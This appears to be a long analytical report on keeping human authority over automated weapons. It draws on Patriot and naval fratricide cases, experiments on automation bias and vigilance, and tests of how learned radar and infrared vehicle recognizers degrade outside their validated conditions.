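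In January 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions remained in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. It is unclear whether they still apply in 2026. The Army's 2020 manual allows commanders to delegate engagement authority, but a general manual doesn't show what the orders in a particular theater currently permit. "Retains" is also slightly ambiguous, because an Air Force commander could hold the authority and still delegate it in advance for ballistic missiles. That would be much less restrictive than the rule of April 2003.

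### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. Friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. The different air defense systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky. Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to an airspace full of friendly aircraft. To fix the third, the board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major system actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

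The remedy in the board's public summary concerns how much the operator does, and the summary does not recommend moving authority over automatic mode to a higher headquarters. An Army lessons-learned briefing went further, recommending that crews operate such systems manually, according to Government Executive. It also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units," which in Army usage probably meant batteries cut off from headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

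The Army Research Laboratory's assessment, which Hawley led and summarized in 2007, had two main recommendations. The first was that the Army reconsider the system's automation, the operator's role and the relationships between command levels, so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions. By Hawley's definition, someone who accepts the computer's recommendation without question is not in effective control, even if they press the button. The second was that the Army develop more expert crews. An Army board had already found Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

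Hawley's findings on staffing also help explain why the battalion did no better than the battery. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery's control station and the battalion's coordination center, so moving a decision from the battery to the battalion was unlikely to add much expertise. Reserving authority to a higher echelon makes sense only if the people on duty there know more, or can see more, than the people below them.

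The 32nd Command recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of Patriot batteries, according to the Arms Control Association. This is close to the reverse of reserving authority for higher command, since it would bring experience down to where the decision arises, much as the Navy does by having a captain aboard each ship. But one officer per battery could not cover every shift. With 40 batteries and three shifts a day, the Army would need 120 senior officers to keep one at every console, and many of them would have no targets on their screens for most of the war.

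By 2017 the Army had added oversight of engagement decisions and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests that the problem outlasted the people involved and the specific settings of 2003.

The inquiries give no good estimate of how often any of the arrangements worked. Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. *Army of None* includes the F-16 incident and gets three in 12, or 25%. Two aircraft in 41,000 friendly sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. These figures all cover the same few nights but measure different things, and none includes the times a crew doubted a track and held its fire.

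Forty American batteries over 30 days make 1,200 battery-days, and nearly all of them passed without an event that anyone investigated. The standby arrangement may have prevented several shots at returning aircraft before it failed on April 2, or it may have prevented none. Investigators can show in detail how a rule failed, which is useful for designing the next one, but uneventful use leaves hardly any record. The F/A-18's loss therefore does not show that the standby arrangement was worse than what came before it.

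The cases support one argument for keeping some authority with senior commanders: a software error can recur in every battery that uses the same software, but a lieutenant can correct only one battery. CNAS argues that the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, and that human control helped keep individual mistakes from turning into mass fratricide. After that loss, commanders changed the settings across the force during the war. The fix was partial because they overlooked the ballistic missile tracks, but no battery crew could have ordered it.

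### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats near the Strait of Hormuz, an F-14 fighter and an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off in close succession from the Iranian airport at Bandar Abbas. The airport handled both civilian and military flights. *Army of None* reports that the ship's crew confused the two tracks. The fighter turned away, while the airliner's normal route took it toward the ship.

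The captain believed that an Iranian fighter was approaching and that it had ignored repeated warnings on military and civilian radio frequencies. He also had reason to fear an attack, because a year earlier missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors aboard another American warship, the USS Stark. He gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died. The airliner had been transmitting its identification signal and following a commercial route, so evidence that it was civilian was available, but the captain did not act on it.

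*Army of None* does not name the Aegis setting the crew was using, but the captain ordered the shot, so a human decided to attack this aircraft. Authority was not held too low, because the captain was the ship's most senior officer, was present and had been following the fight.

Scharre concludes that more automation might have helped. Under a well-written doctrine statement, the system should not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with a working transponder, and a computer does not lose track of an airliner because a gun battle is under way at the same time. This is plausible if the statement relied on features that the ship measures directly, such as speed. But if it relied on an identity that the crew had entered by hand, the computer would have acted on their mistake.

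The case also gives reason not to assume that semiautomatic mode is the safe setting. When a senior commander withholds automatic mode, people who may be overloaded must decide whether to fire. Under the conditional rule, a unit returns to human approval of each shot when a condition fails, so the rule reduces risk only if people judge those shots better than the computer would.

### The Gettysburg

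The Gettysburg had far more modern equipment and could draw on the lessons of 1988. Shortly before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024, in the Red Sea, it fired two missiles at Super Hornets based on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One hit its target after the two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other missed by one or two plane lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

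The investigators attributed the decision to shoot to the captain. They judged it wrong in light of all the information available, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also found that the captain had low situational awareness, which the watch team could not help restore. Neither of these accounts names the engagement mode. A "decision to shoot" could mean that the captain ordered each shot in a setting that needs a human action, or that Auto-Special was active and the captain had someone turn the firing key to green. The ship did not fire at the third jet, which is weak evidence that a person was still controlling each launch.

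The public findings are much clearer on what the captain knew or believed. American aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the captain, who called superiors to object. Later, people aboard the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system had two of the jets still in the air tagged as "unknown," and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

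Several of the things that could have corrected this belief were not working properly:

- Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, went down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks.
- The friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know that it was not working.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
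- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Together these come close to a list of failed conditions. If the strike group had let a ship fire at unknown tracks on its captain's authority only while its data link and friend-or-foe system both worked, the restriction would have applied that night. It might have led someone to ask the carrier whether any jets were still in the air. But the watch believed that the equipment was working, so the crew would have thought the conditions were met. TWZ reports that the friend-or-foe problem also affected other ships, so their crews could have made the same mistake.

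Higher command also had the power to stop the shooting. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio told the ship to stop shooting. The battle watch captain, apparently the staff's duty officer, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire, according to Air Force Times. Both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26. Even a quick order would have come too late for the first jet and barely in time to prevent the second launch, so the power to intervene from above was of little use at this speed.

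There was also no clearly separate air defense authority to check the captain's judgment, since the Gettysburg served as the group's air defense command. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, however, and took no part in planning that day's strike. It had formal control of the air defense but lacked much of the knowledge that the role requires. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. Such backup matters particularly where one person holds all the authority, because otherwise no one stops that person's error before a missile is fired.

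Giving the captain less authority would have carried its own risk. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and a captain who had to ask permission before each shot could have lost the ship's crew. A rule might instead have required one check on unknown tracks near the carrier, such as a call to the carrier's air controllers, whenever the identification equipment was in doubt. That check would have taken seconds if the voice circuits were working and people answered, although some calls that night went unacknowledged.

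Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's equipment problems and limited proficiency, and that a better assessment would have led people to ask more questions. None of those problems alone would necessarily have justified restricting the ship's permission to fire. A senior commander is well placed to judge their combined risk across a force, but only if they are reported, and TWZ notes that information about the equipment failures had not properly reached the chain of command.

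## Experiments on people who supervise or approve automated systems

The conditional rule relies on an operator to notice when a condition no longer holds and on a senior officer to decide whether automatic mode suits the situation. Experiments bearing on the operator's role have found that people miss rare events during long watches, and that some abandon a correct judgment when software disagrees with it, though future Army officers did this less often than civilians of similar age. No published experiment seems to have tested the senior officer's role. The rule therefore rests on an untested assumption that a distant senior officer judges the situation better than the crew does.

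### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). An operator makes an error of omission, for example, by leaving drones in automatic mode over an untested town because no alarm sounded.

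The main recent experiment with military participants measured only errors of commission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

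In the easier rounds, participants could check the picture against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. Their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

West Point's training may explain the gap, but the two groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against guessing as the explanation.

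The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice that deserves trust. It matters here because a crew that returns to semiautomatic mode and ignores correct warnings will let attackers through. Kahn and colleagues report aversion rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but these figures are probably too high. Each cadet did five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so the cadets should have had about 520 easy rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

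One part of the design bears directly on the validated envelope. The experimenters described some advisers as having had extensive testing "under these conditions" and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the tested advisers, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, where the label raised switching on AI advice by less than two percentage points. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive.)

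Officers may therefore pay attention to a statement about testing, and the rule depends on their doing so. But the experimenters set the accuracy at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, and the cadets could not find this out. Similarly, a commander who reads that a recognizer is valid for "open country" has little way to know whether that is true unless someone checks the claim against the actual terrain.

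The larger experiment also gives a reason to be careful with short training courses. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers in response to AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These rates combine good and bad advice, and they compare different people rather than the same people before and after a course. Still, a one-day briefing could plausibly make an approver more willing to defer to a recognizer without teaching them when to doubt it.

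### Watching for a change that rarely comes

Research on long watches began in 1943, when Britain commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). His laboratory studies found that people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of work on this decline.

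Since the 1960s, researchers have separated two possible causes. The watcher may become worse at telling a real signal from background, or may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory measures the first with a quantity called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, $F$ is the share of ordinary moments that the watcher reports as signals, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

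Suppose an operator watching for changes in conditions starts by reporting 80% of real changes, with false alarms in 10% of ordinary periods. Sensitivity is then about 2.1. Two hours later, the operator reports only 65% of changes. If false alarms have dropped to 4%, sensitivity is still 2.1, so the operator can tell the difference as well as before but has become more reluctant to speak up. If false alarms are still at 10%, sensitivity has fallen to about 1.7. (All these numbers are invented.)

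A fresh operator would help in the second case. In the first, the commander could make it easier to report a doubtful change, for example by not blaming crews for false alarms. Operators would tend to be more reluctant to report under a rule that, after every report, the crew loses its automatic mode and has to talk to brigade headquarters.

It is uncertain how much vigilance declines during real watches. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the decline but only four in real workplaces, two of them on radar. In one, detection fell after 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft, but the report gave few details and omitted the number of participants. The other mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. In the Army's own assessment after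 2003, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) nevertheless call it well established that people make very poor monitors.

The laboratory signals are also briefer than most failed operating conditions. A blip may last a second, while farmland stays flooded for days, so the operator has many chances to notice. But a flood can also rise so slowly that the operator sees no change at any one moment.

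A good recognizer may make its supervisor less alert. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people supervising automation that rarely fails can also lose the ability to predict what it will do. If this applies to weapons, months of good performance inside the operating envelope would leave a crew poorly prepared when the system moved outside it.

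### Approving a shot or vetoing it

An old, small experiment with simulated drones compared ordering each shot, as in semiautomatic mode, with only being able to veto shots. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people, nine of them Air Force officers or officer trainees, each supervised four strike drones in two 30-minute sessions. Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation. At the three lower levels, they ordered every shot themselves. At the highest, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action during a warning period of up to 30 seconds.

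During the sessions, messages removed some targets from the strike list, and firing at a removed target counted as a critical error. This resembles permission lapsing partway through a mission, except that a red message and a sound announced the change.

The veto group scored best overall, and its drones spent the least time waiting. Participants made eight wrongful attacks, seven of them in the busier session. According to the report's summary, the veto group made more of these errors, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The group with the least automation also did badly in the busier session.

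The experiment was too small to settle the question. Each group had about nine chances to make this error in the busy session. If two groups were equally error-prone and made five errors between them, the errors would split four to one or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

The veto group also scored highest on understanding the current situation. But that score depended partly on how long drones sat idle at their targets, and automatic firing shortens that time regardless of how well the operator understands the situation.

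Military writers often prefer approval anyway. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from a NATO-accredited air power center, recommends approval because an operator who has to agree to each action stays engaged. The essay makes an exception for cases with almost no time to respond. These include many of the ballistic missile attacks for which Patriot has an automatic mode, so the advice doesn't help much with the hardest choices.

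A supervisor with a veto also has to decide when to use it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve incidents in an imagined future system in which aircraft chose more of their own routes and controllers handled only the exceptions. They found that early intervention was appealing but hard to justify and carry out, and that late intervention was just as difficult. An operator watching fog roll in faces the same dilemma. The recognizer may still be working well when the fog is thin, but by the time it has plainly failed, a missile may be in the air. The conditional rule helps here. If it requires automatic mode to end when visibility drops below two kilometers, the operator does not have to justify stopping early.

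### Writing the conditions in advance

The experiment closest to testing how people set conditions in advance involved moderating online comments. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) recruited 240 online workers, most of whom wrote rules for when a model that detects abusive comments could act. Each rule was a keyword, and the model could flag a comment only if it contained one of the chosen words. Half of the participants worked on Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on. The other half worked on Reddit comments, which are written differently and on which the model made more mistakes.

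On both sites, the rules increased the share of flagged comments that were abusive, compared with letting the model act alone. On Wikipedia, the combination also did better than a comparison group whose rules flagged every comment containing a chosen word, without any model, but on Reddit it did not. The conditions limited the harm from using the model on unfamiliar material, but people could have done about as well without the model.

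Some participants also saw a list of words the model typically relied on. On Reddit, their combined rules were less precise than those of participants who saw only the model's predictions. A briefing on how a recognizer works might similarly mislead a commander about how the recognizer will perform in conditions that are new to it.

People with little expertise could write useful conditions, which is encouraging for the rule. However, they could search real comments from the site and see how the model handled them, while a brigade commander may have no images of the town a company is about to enter. Lai and colleagues also propose the method for large numbers of relatively low-stakes decisions, such as deleting comments, which a moderator can restore.

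Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data, although the model performed worse there. If drone operators do the same, they will trust the recognizer most after the authorized operating conditions no longer hold. *Warnings and Endorsements* proposes a related hypothesis, that people correct AI predictions by similar amounts in familiar and unfamiliar cases, although they should correct the unfamiliar ones more.

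### From the laboratory to a command post

These experiments differ from a command post in who took part, what was at stake and how participants could discover a problem.

| Experiment | Participants | How they could discover a problem | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | Compare the aircraft with a guide | For cadets, bonus points worth 0.1% of a course |
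| Mitchell and colleagues | Mostly Air Force officers and trainees | Read a message that arrived with a sound | $10 an hour and a $50 prize |
| Lai and colleagues | Online workers | Search comments and judge the model's labels | Base pay and a bonus of up to $2 |

Newer studies of drone supervision can have the same limitation as the 2005 study. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched ten 40-second flight videos, and a sound signaled when a situation had become critical. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject every option. This tests how people respond to an alert, but the conditional rule also depends on someone noticing a change without one.

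The error rates in these experiments probably don't predict those of real crews well. The AI's advice to the cadets was wrong about half the time, while a recognizer within its operating envelope might be wrong 3% of the time. Given Lyell and Coiera's finding, operators of the better system could be more likely to follow its rare mistakes. However, real crews have colleagues, training on their own equipment and a much stronger reason to be careful.

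Civilians also seem to be an imperfect substitute for soldiers, at least for estimating how often soldiers err, because the cadets had a lower error rate. This casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's 2023 argument that the public could stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. Cadets, too, are a weak substitute for a brigade commander with two decades of service, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants and mid- to late-career officers. There is also little evidence from real air defense crews, as Drzymala and colleagues noted in 2019.

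The general tendencies to follow wrong advice and miss rare signals are more likely to carry over. People with different jobs and incentives have shown both, and there is little reason to think that rank alone prevents them.

### A senior officer at a distance

A distant approver has some advantages. The officer at headquarters is not under fire, may have minutes instead of seconds to decide, and may learn from other units' reports about a problem that one crew can't see. Participants in the nine-country experiment changed their answers in response to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that people under pressure rely more on software.

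But those rounds combined time pressure with pictures that hid more of the aircraft. The distant officer has more time but sees less, since only the crew can see the fog and the fishing boats. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, so it doesn't show which would matter more at a headquarters.

Approval can also become a habit. If 49 of every 50 requests for automatic mode come from inside the envelope, an officer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time, and each uneventful day will make the approvals seem sound. The research on long watches suggests that such an officer would become slower to object, but researchers would need to confirm this in approvers.

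The officer's wider picture may also come from similar software. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, U.S. Central Command used an AI system called Maven to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If a brigade's map shows vehicles that the company's own recognizer has labeled, an officer can't tell from the map that the labels are wrong. The Patriot battalion had a similar problem in 2003 when it relied on its batteries' tracks.

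*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026; distinct from Devitt's proposal of the same title) argues that people should command autonomous systems rather than control them closely. It draws on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to make local decisions. On this view, the brigade commander should set the conditions and leave the company to judge whether they hold. The argument is conceptual, and an experiment would have to establish whether companies judge the conditions well.

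### The missing experiment

Kahn and colleagues point out that senior people in an organization can cause errors by ordering operators to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest that experiments with teams could test this. A similar experiment could test the conditional rule.

Crews would run simulated drones with a real recognizer whose error rates the experimenters had measured on many kinds of terrain. Sometimes the terrain or weather would fall outside the conditions the recognizer had been validated for, usually without an alert. One group of crews would decide for themselves when to use automatic mode. Four other groups would need approval from a captain or a colonel, either in the same room or over a slow, unreliable link, with one group for each combination so that the effects of rank and distance could be separated. Everyone would receive the same test results,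 because otherwise a colonel might do better only because he had read them.

The experimenters would count how often a crew stayed in automatic mode after a condition for using it was no longer met, without making an informed decision to continue. They would also count the attackers that got through because an approver refused automatic mode, or answered too late, when it was safe to use. The second count is needed because an approver who refused every request would have no errors on the first.

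Suppose crews deciding alone wrongly stay in automatic mode after 30% of lapses, and a good approver halves that rate. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 120 independent lapses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a team's decisions tend to be similar. If each team faced ten lapses and the correlation between its decisions were 0.1, each group would need about 230 lapses, or 23 teams. Five groups would need 115 teams.

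Finding the officers may be feasible. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reports that the U.S. Air Force's third DASH experiment on human-machine teams included American, Canadian and British operators with junior and senior levels of experience.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because lapses have to be rare or approvers will be unusually alert. If one request in 20 involved a lapse, each team would have to handle 200 requests, which would take almost 17 hours at five minutes each. The experimenters could use more teams for shorter periods, but they would learn less about habit.

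If a colonel on a remote link did no better than a captain in the room when both had the same test results, an army would have little reason to move the authority to approve automatic engagement to the higher rank.

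## Tests of whether a learned recognizer's limits can be stated and observed

In recent tests on radar images of vehicles, unfamiliar surroundings and viewing angles degraded learned recognizers' performance far more than changes in the radar's own settings. This partly supports the conditional rule, because an officer can usually find out where a weapon is operating and how steeply its radar points down. Other limits are much harder to observe. In one realistic test, software that flags unfamiliar images missed 44% to 77% of the recognizers' errors. People may not notice a new decoy until after the weapon has fired at it.

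### Operating domains for cars and aircraft

An "operational design domain" is the set of conditions that engineers designed a system to handle. For self-driving cars, these typically include types of road, ranges of speed and environmental conditions, as Weyns and Andersson explain in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023). The car should detect when the conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, for example by pulling over when it starts to snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf applies the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that without a defined domain, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks.

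A design domain consists of the conditions designers intend a system to handle, so it can include snow before anyone has tested the system in snow, whereas a validated envelope depends on test results.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain from data instead of driving scenarios. It lists each parameter, its permitted range and, where it matters, how often different values occur. The parameters usually fall into three groups: the environment (temperature, rain, dust), the operation (altitude, speed, pitch) and the health of the system (such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails).

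The ranges together define a box with one dimension per parameter. The real domain is often smaller than the box, because some combinations of permitted values are impossible or unwanted. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a component with a learned model helps an aircraft take off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet satisfies both ranges, but the engineers exclude this case because no runway is that high. They also have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to sea level and above. The rest of the component has to keep inputs outside these limits from reaching the model.

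The example also includes a failure that this kind of list can't prevent. The only parameters are altitude and speed, but air temperature also affects the Mach number. On a hot day, the model may respond wrongly to an input that looks ordinary. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring in flight may not detect such cases, since engineers who knew which feature to watch would already have made it a parameter. A monitor can sometimes catch the effect instead, if the model's output is outside the possible range. That would rarely help with a recognizer that picks one of ten vehicle types, because a wrong label would still be one of the ten permitted outputs.

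### Limits that hold separately but not together

A rule that gives each condition its own range can permit combinations that nobody has tested. For example, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large public set of radar images taken from a drone, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, five kinds of scene and two radar bands, X and Ku. But the collectors used both bands at the factory and only the X band in the city, and they placed only 11 of the vehicle types in woodland and on bare soil.

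If a commander relied on this collection to permit "any of the 40 types, any of the five scenes, either band", the permission would cover 400 combinations of type, scene and band, but the collection covers at most 244 of them. The permission would include Ku-band images of city streets, although the collection has none. It also would not restrict the weather or time of day, although the collectors worked mostly at night, in light wind, with no rain or snow.

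Listing the tested combinations instead of the separate ranges would fix this, but just ten parameters with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Testers therefore have to decide which combinations matter, and they can be wrong.

An experiment in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* measured how much an untested combination can reduce recognition performance. The networks trained on images from two look-down angles. Thirty vehicle types had training images at both angles, while the other ten had them only at the first. The test used the second angle. For the ten types, the training images had included the vehicle and the angle, but never together.

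With angles of 15 and 60 degrees, the networks correctly classified 68.6% of images of the thirty types but only 9.0% of images of the ten. Accuracy on the ten types was higher, at 22.4%, when the networks had no images of any vehicle at 60 degrees. The networks seem to have learned to classify any vehicle at 60 degrees as one of the types they had images of at that angle. They labeled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other thirty. With angles of 30 and 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten types fell only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

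The paper suggests a simple check that uses only information the weapon already has. For each candidate vehicle, the software computes the gap between the current angle and the nearest angle in the library, and it refers the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to cover every vehicle that might plausibly be in the area, which takes an intelligence estimate as well as an angle. Suppose the library has no images of a certain truck from 60 degrees, and the network misclassifies the truck as a bus that the library covers well from that angle. A check on the bus alone would not refer the image to an analyst.

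### From one grass field to new scenes

The U.S. Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the MSTAR images in the late 1990s. The set includes a standard test and harder "extended operating conditions." These include steeper angles, added noise, and different versions of the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the T-72 tank, according to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*. Other researchers have varied the equipment fitted to the vehicles or hidden part of the vehicle, and have now devised more than 50 such arrangements.

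These tests used sensible variables from early on. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists much the same ones among those that alter a vehicle's radar image, along with camouflage, materials and the position of moving parts. But the MSTAR vehicles sat in a single grass field, so no arrangement of the images could show how a recognizer performs in a town. Researchers had warned by 2005 that recognizers were using the shared background. Modern networks score about 99% on the standard test, which is no longer very informative.

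*ATRNet-STAR* separates the causes better by changing one factor at a time. The table gives results for ConvNeXt, a widely used image network, and for the best of the ten networks tested. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| What changed between training and test | ConvNeXt | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random split of the images) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar band, from X to Ku | 88.4% | 89.2% |
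| Polarization (the orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Look-down angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |

Some of the fall comes from smaller training sets, since the random split had about three times as many training images as most of the other tests. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the tests of polarization and look-down angle used training sets of similar size, yet ConvNeXt scored 83% in one and 43% in the other.

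A commander can control or anticipate only some of these causes. The radar's band and polarization are settings on the weapon, and changing them did fairly little harm. Changes in the scene and the look-down angle did a lot of harm, but people can know both in advance. No commander can guarantee the direction from which the radar sees a vehicle, because it depends partly on how the enemy driver has parked, so testers would have to cover all directions before approving the weapon.

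*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* examined the angle more closely, with the amount of training data held fixed. Accuracy was 83% to 89% at a network's own training angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. If accuracy fell evenly over the first 15 degrees, it would drop about two percentage points per degree. But the images come only in steps of 15 degrees, so the results don't show whether accuracy falls steadily or stays high for ten degrees and then drops sharply. It is therefore unclear whether 20 degrees would be a minor or a serious excursion for the hypothetical brigade's drones, whose permission covers 15 to 17 degrees.

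The same paper gives evidence that the network's reliance on background is only part of the reason it fails in new scenes. Hiding most of the background raised accuracy on those scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, recovering only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Buildings and trees also cast radar shadows over vehicles and add their own reflections, which changes how the vehicle itself looks. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images still scored only 16.8% on the new scenes.

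Infrared images show a similar pattern. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three drone collections and tested it on two others. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed vehicles and false detections. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from its own collections, 50.8 on a collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on one from drones flying at 5 to 20 meters instead of 40 to 120. The collections also differ in cameras and places, so height is probably not the only cause of the lower score.

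Adding real infrared images from the new collections to the training set raised the two lower scores to 67.5 and 52.3. For the low-flying drones, this took only 1,028 training images. Eker and colleagues also used another model to turn ordinary color photographs of the new places, which are much easier to get, into imitation infrared images. Training on these together with grayscale copies of the photographs gave roughly 60% to 70% of the improvement from real infrared images. An army could therefore extend a recognizer's limits fairly easily before moving into a new area. But each extension produces a different recognizer from the one that was authorized.

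### How well software notices unfamiliar images

Some conditions are hard to write down but might still be detectable, because images taken under them don't resemble the training images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a leading detector of this kind. Most of the team works at U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicles, after adding heavy random noise to help the networks cope with real images. The detector works in four steps:

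1. For each reference image from the training set, record the 256 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label. Images that the network treats as alike have similar numbers.
2. Scale each set of numbers to the same overall length, and measure the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbor.
3. Set a threshold so that 99% of these distances fall within it.
4. For a new image, compute the same numbers and find the distance to the nearest reference image. If it exceeds the threshold, flag the image as unfamiliar.

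The detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise, but these are easy cases that a drone's radar is unlikely to produce. The harder cases involve the same vehicles under different conditions. The table shows the range across the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined in detail. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Test images | Network was right | Detector flagged | Errors it missed | Right answers it flagged |
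|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 94–96% | 1–2% | 89–95% | About 1% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 91–99% | 48–92% | 6–24% | 48–93% |
| Real, from similar angles | 69–87% | 16–32% | 44–77% | 14–29% |
| Real, from about 30 degrees | 26–81% | 82–96% | 0–14% | 71–95% |

The third row is probably closest to what a commander would face, since a weapon trained partly on simulated images has to work on real ones. The most accurate of the four networks made 172 errors there. The detector missed 76 of them and also flagged 336 of the network's 1,173 correct answers.

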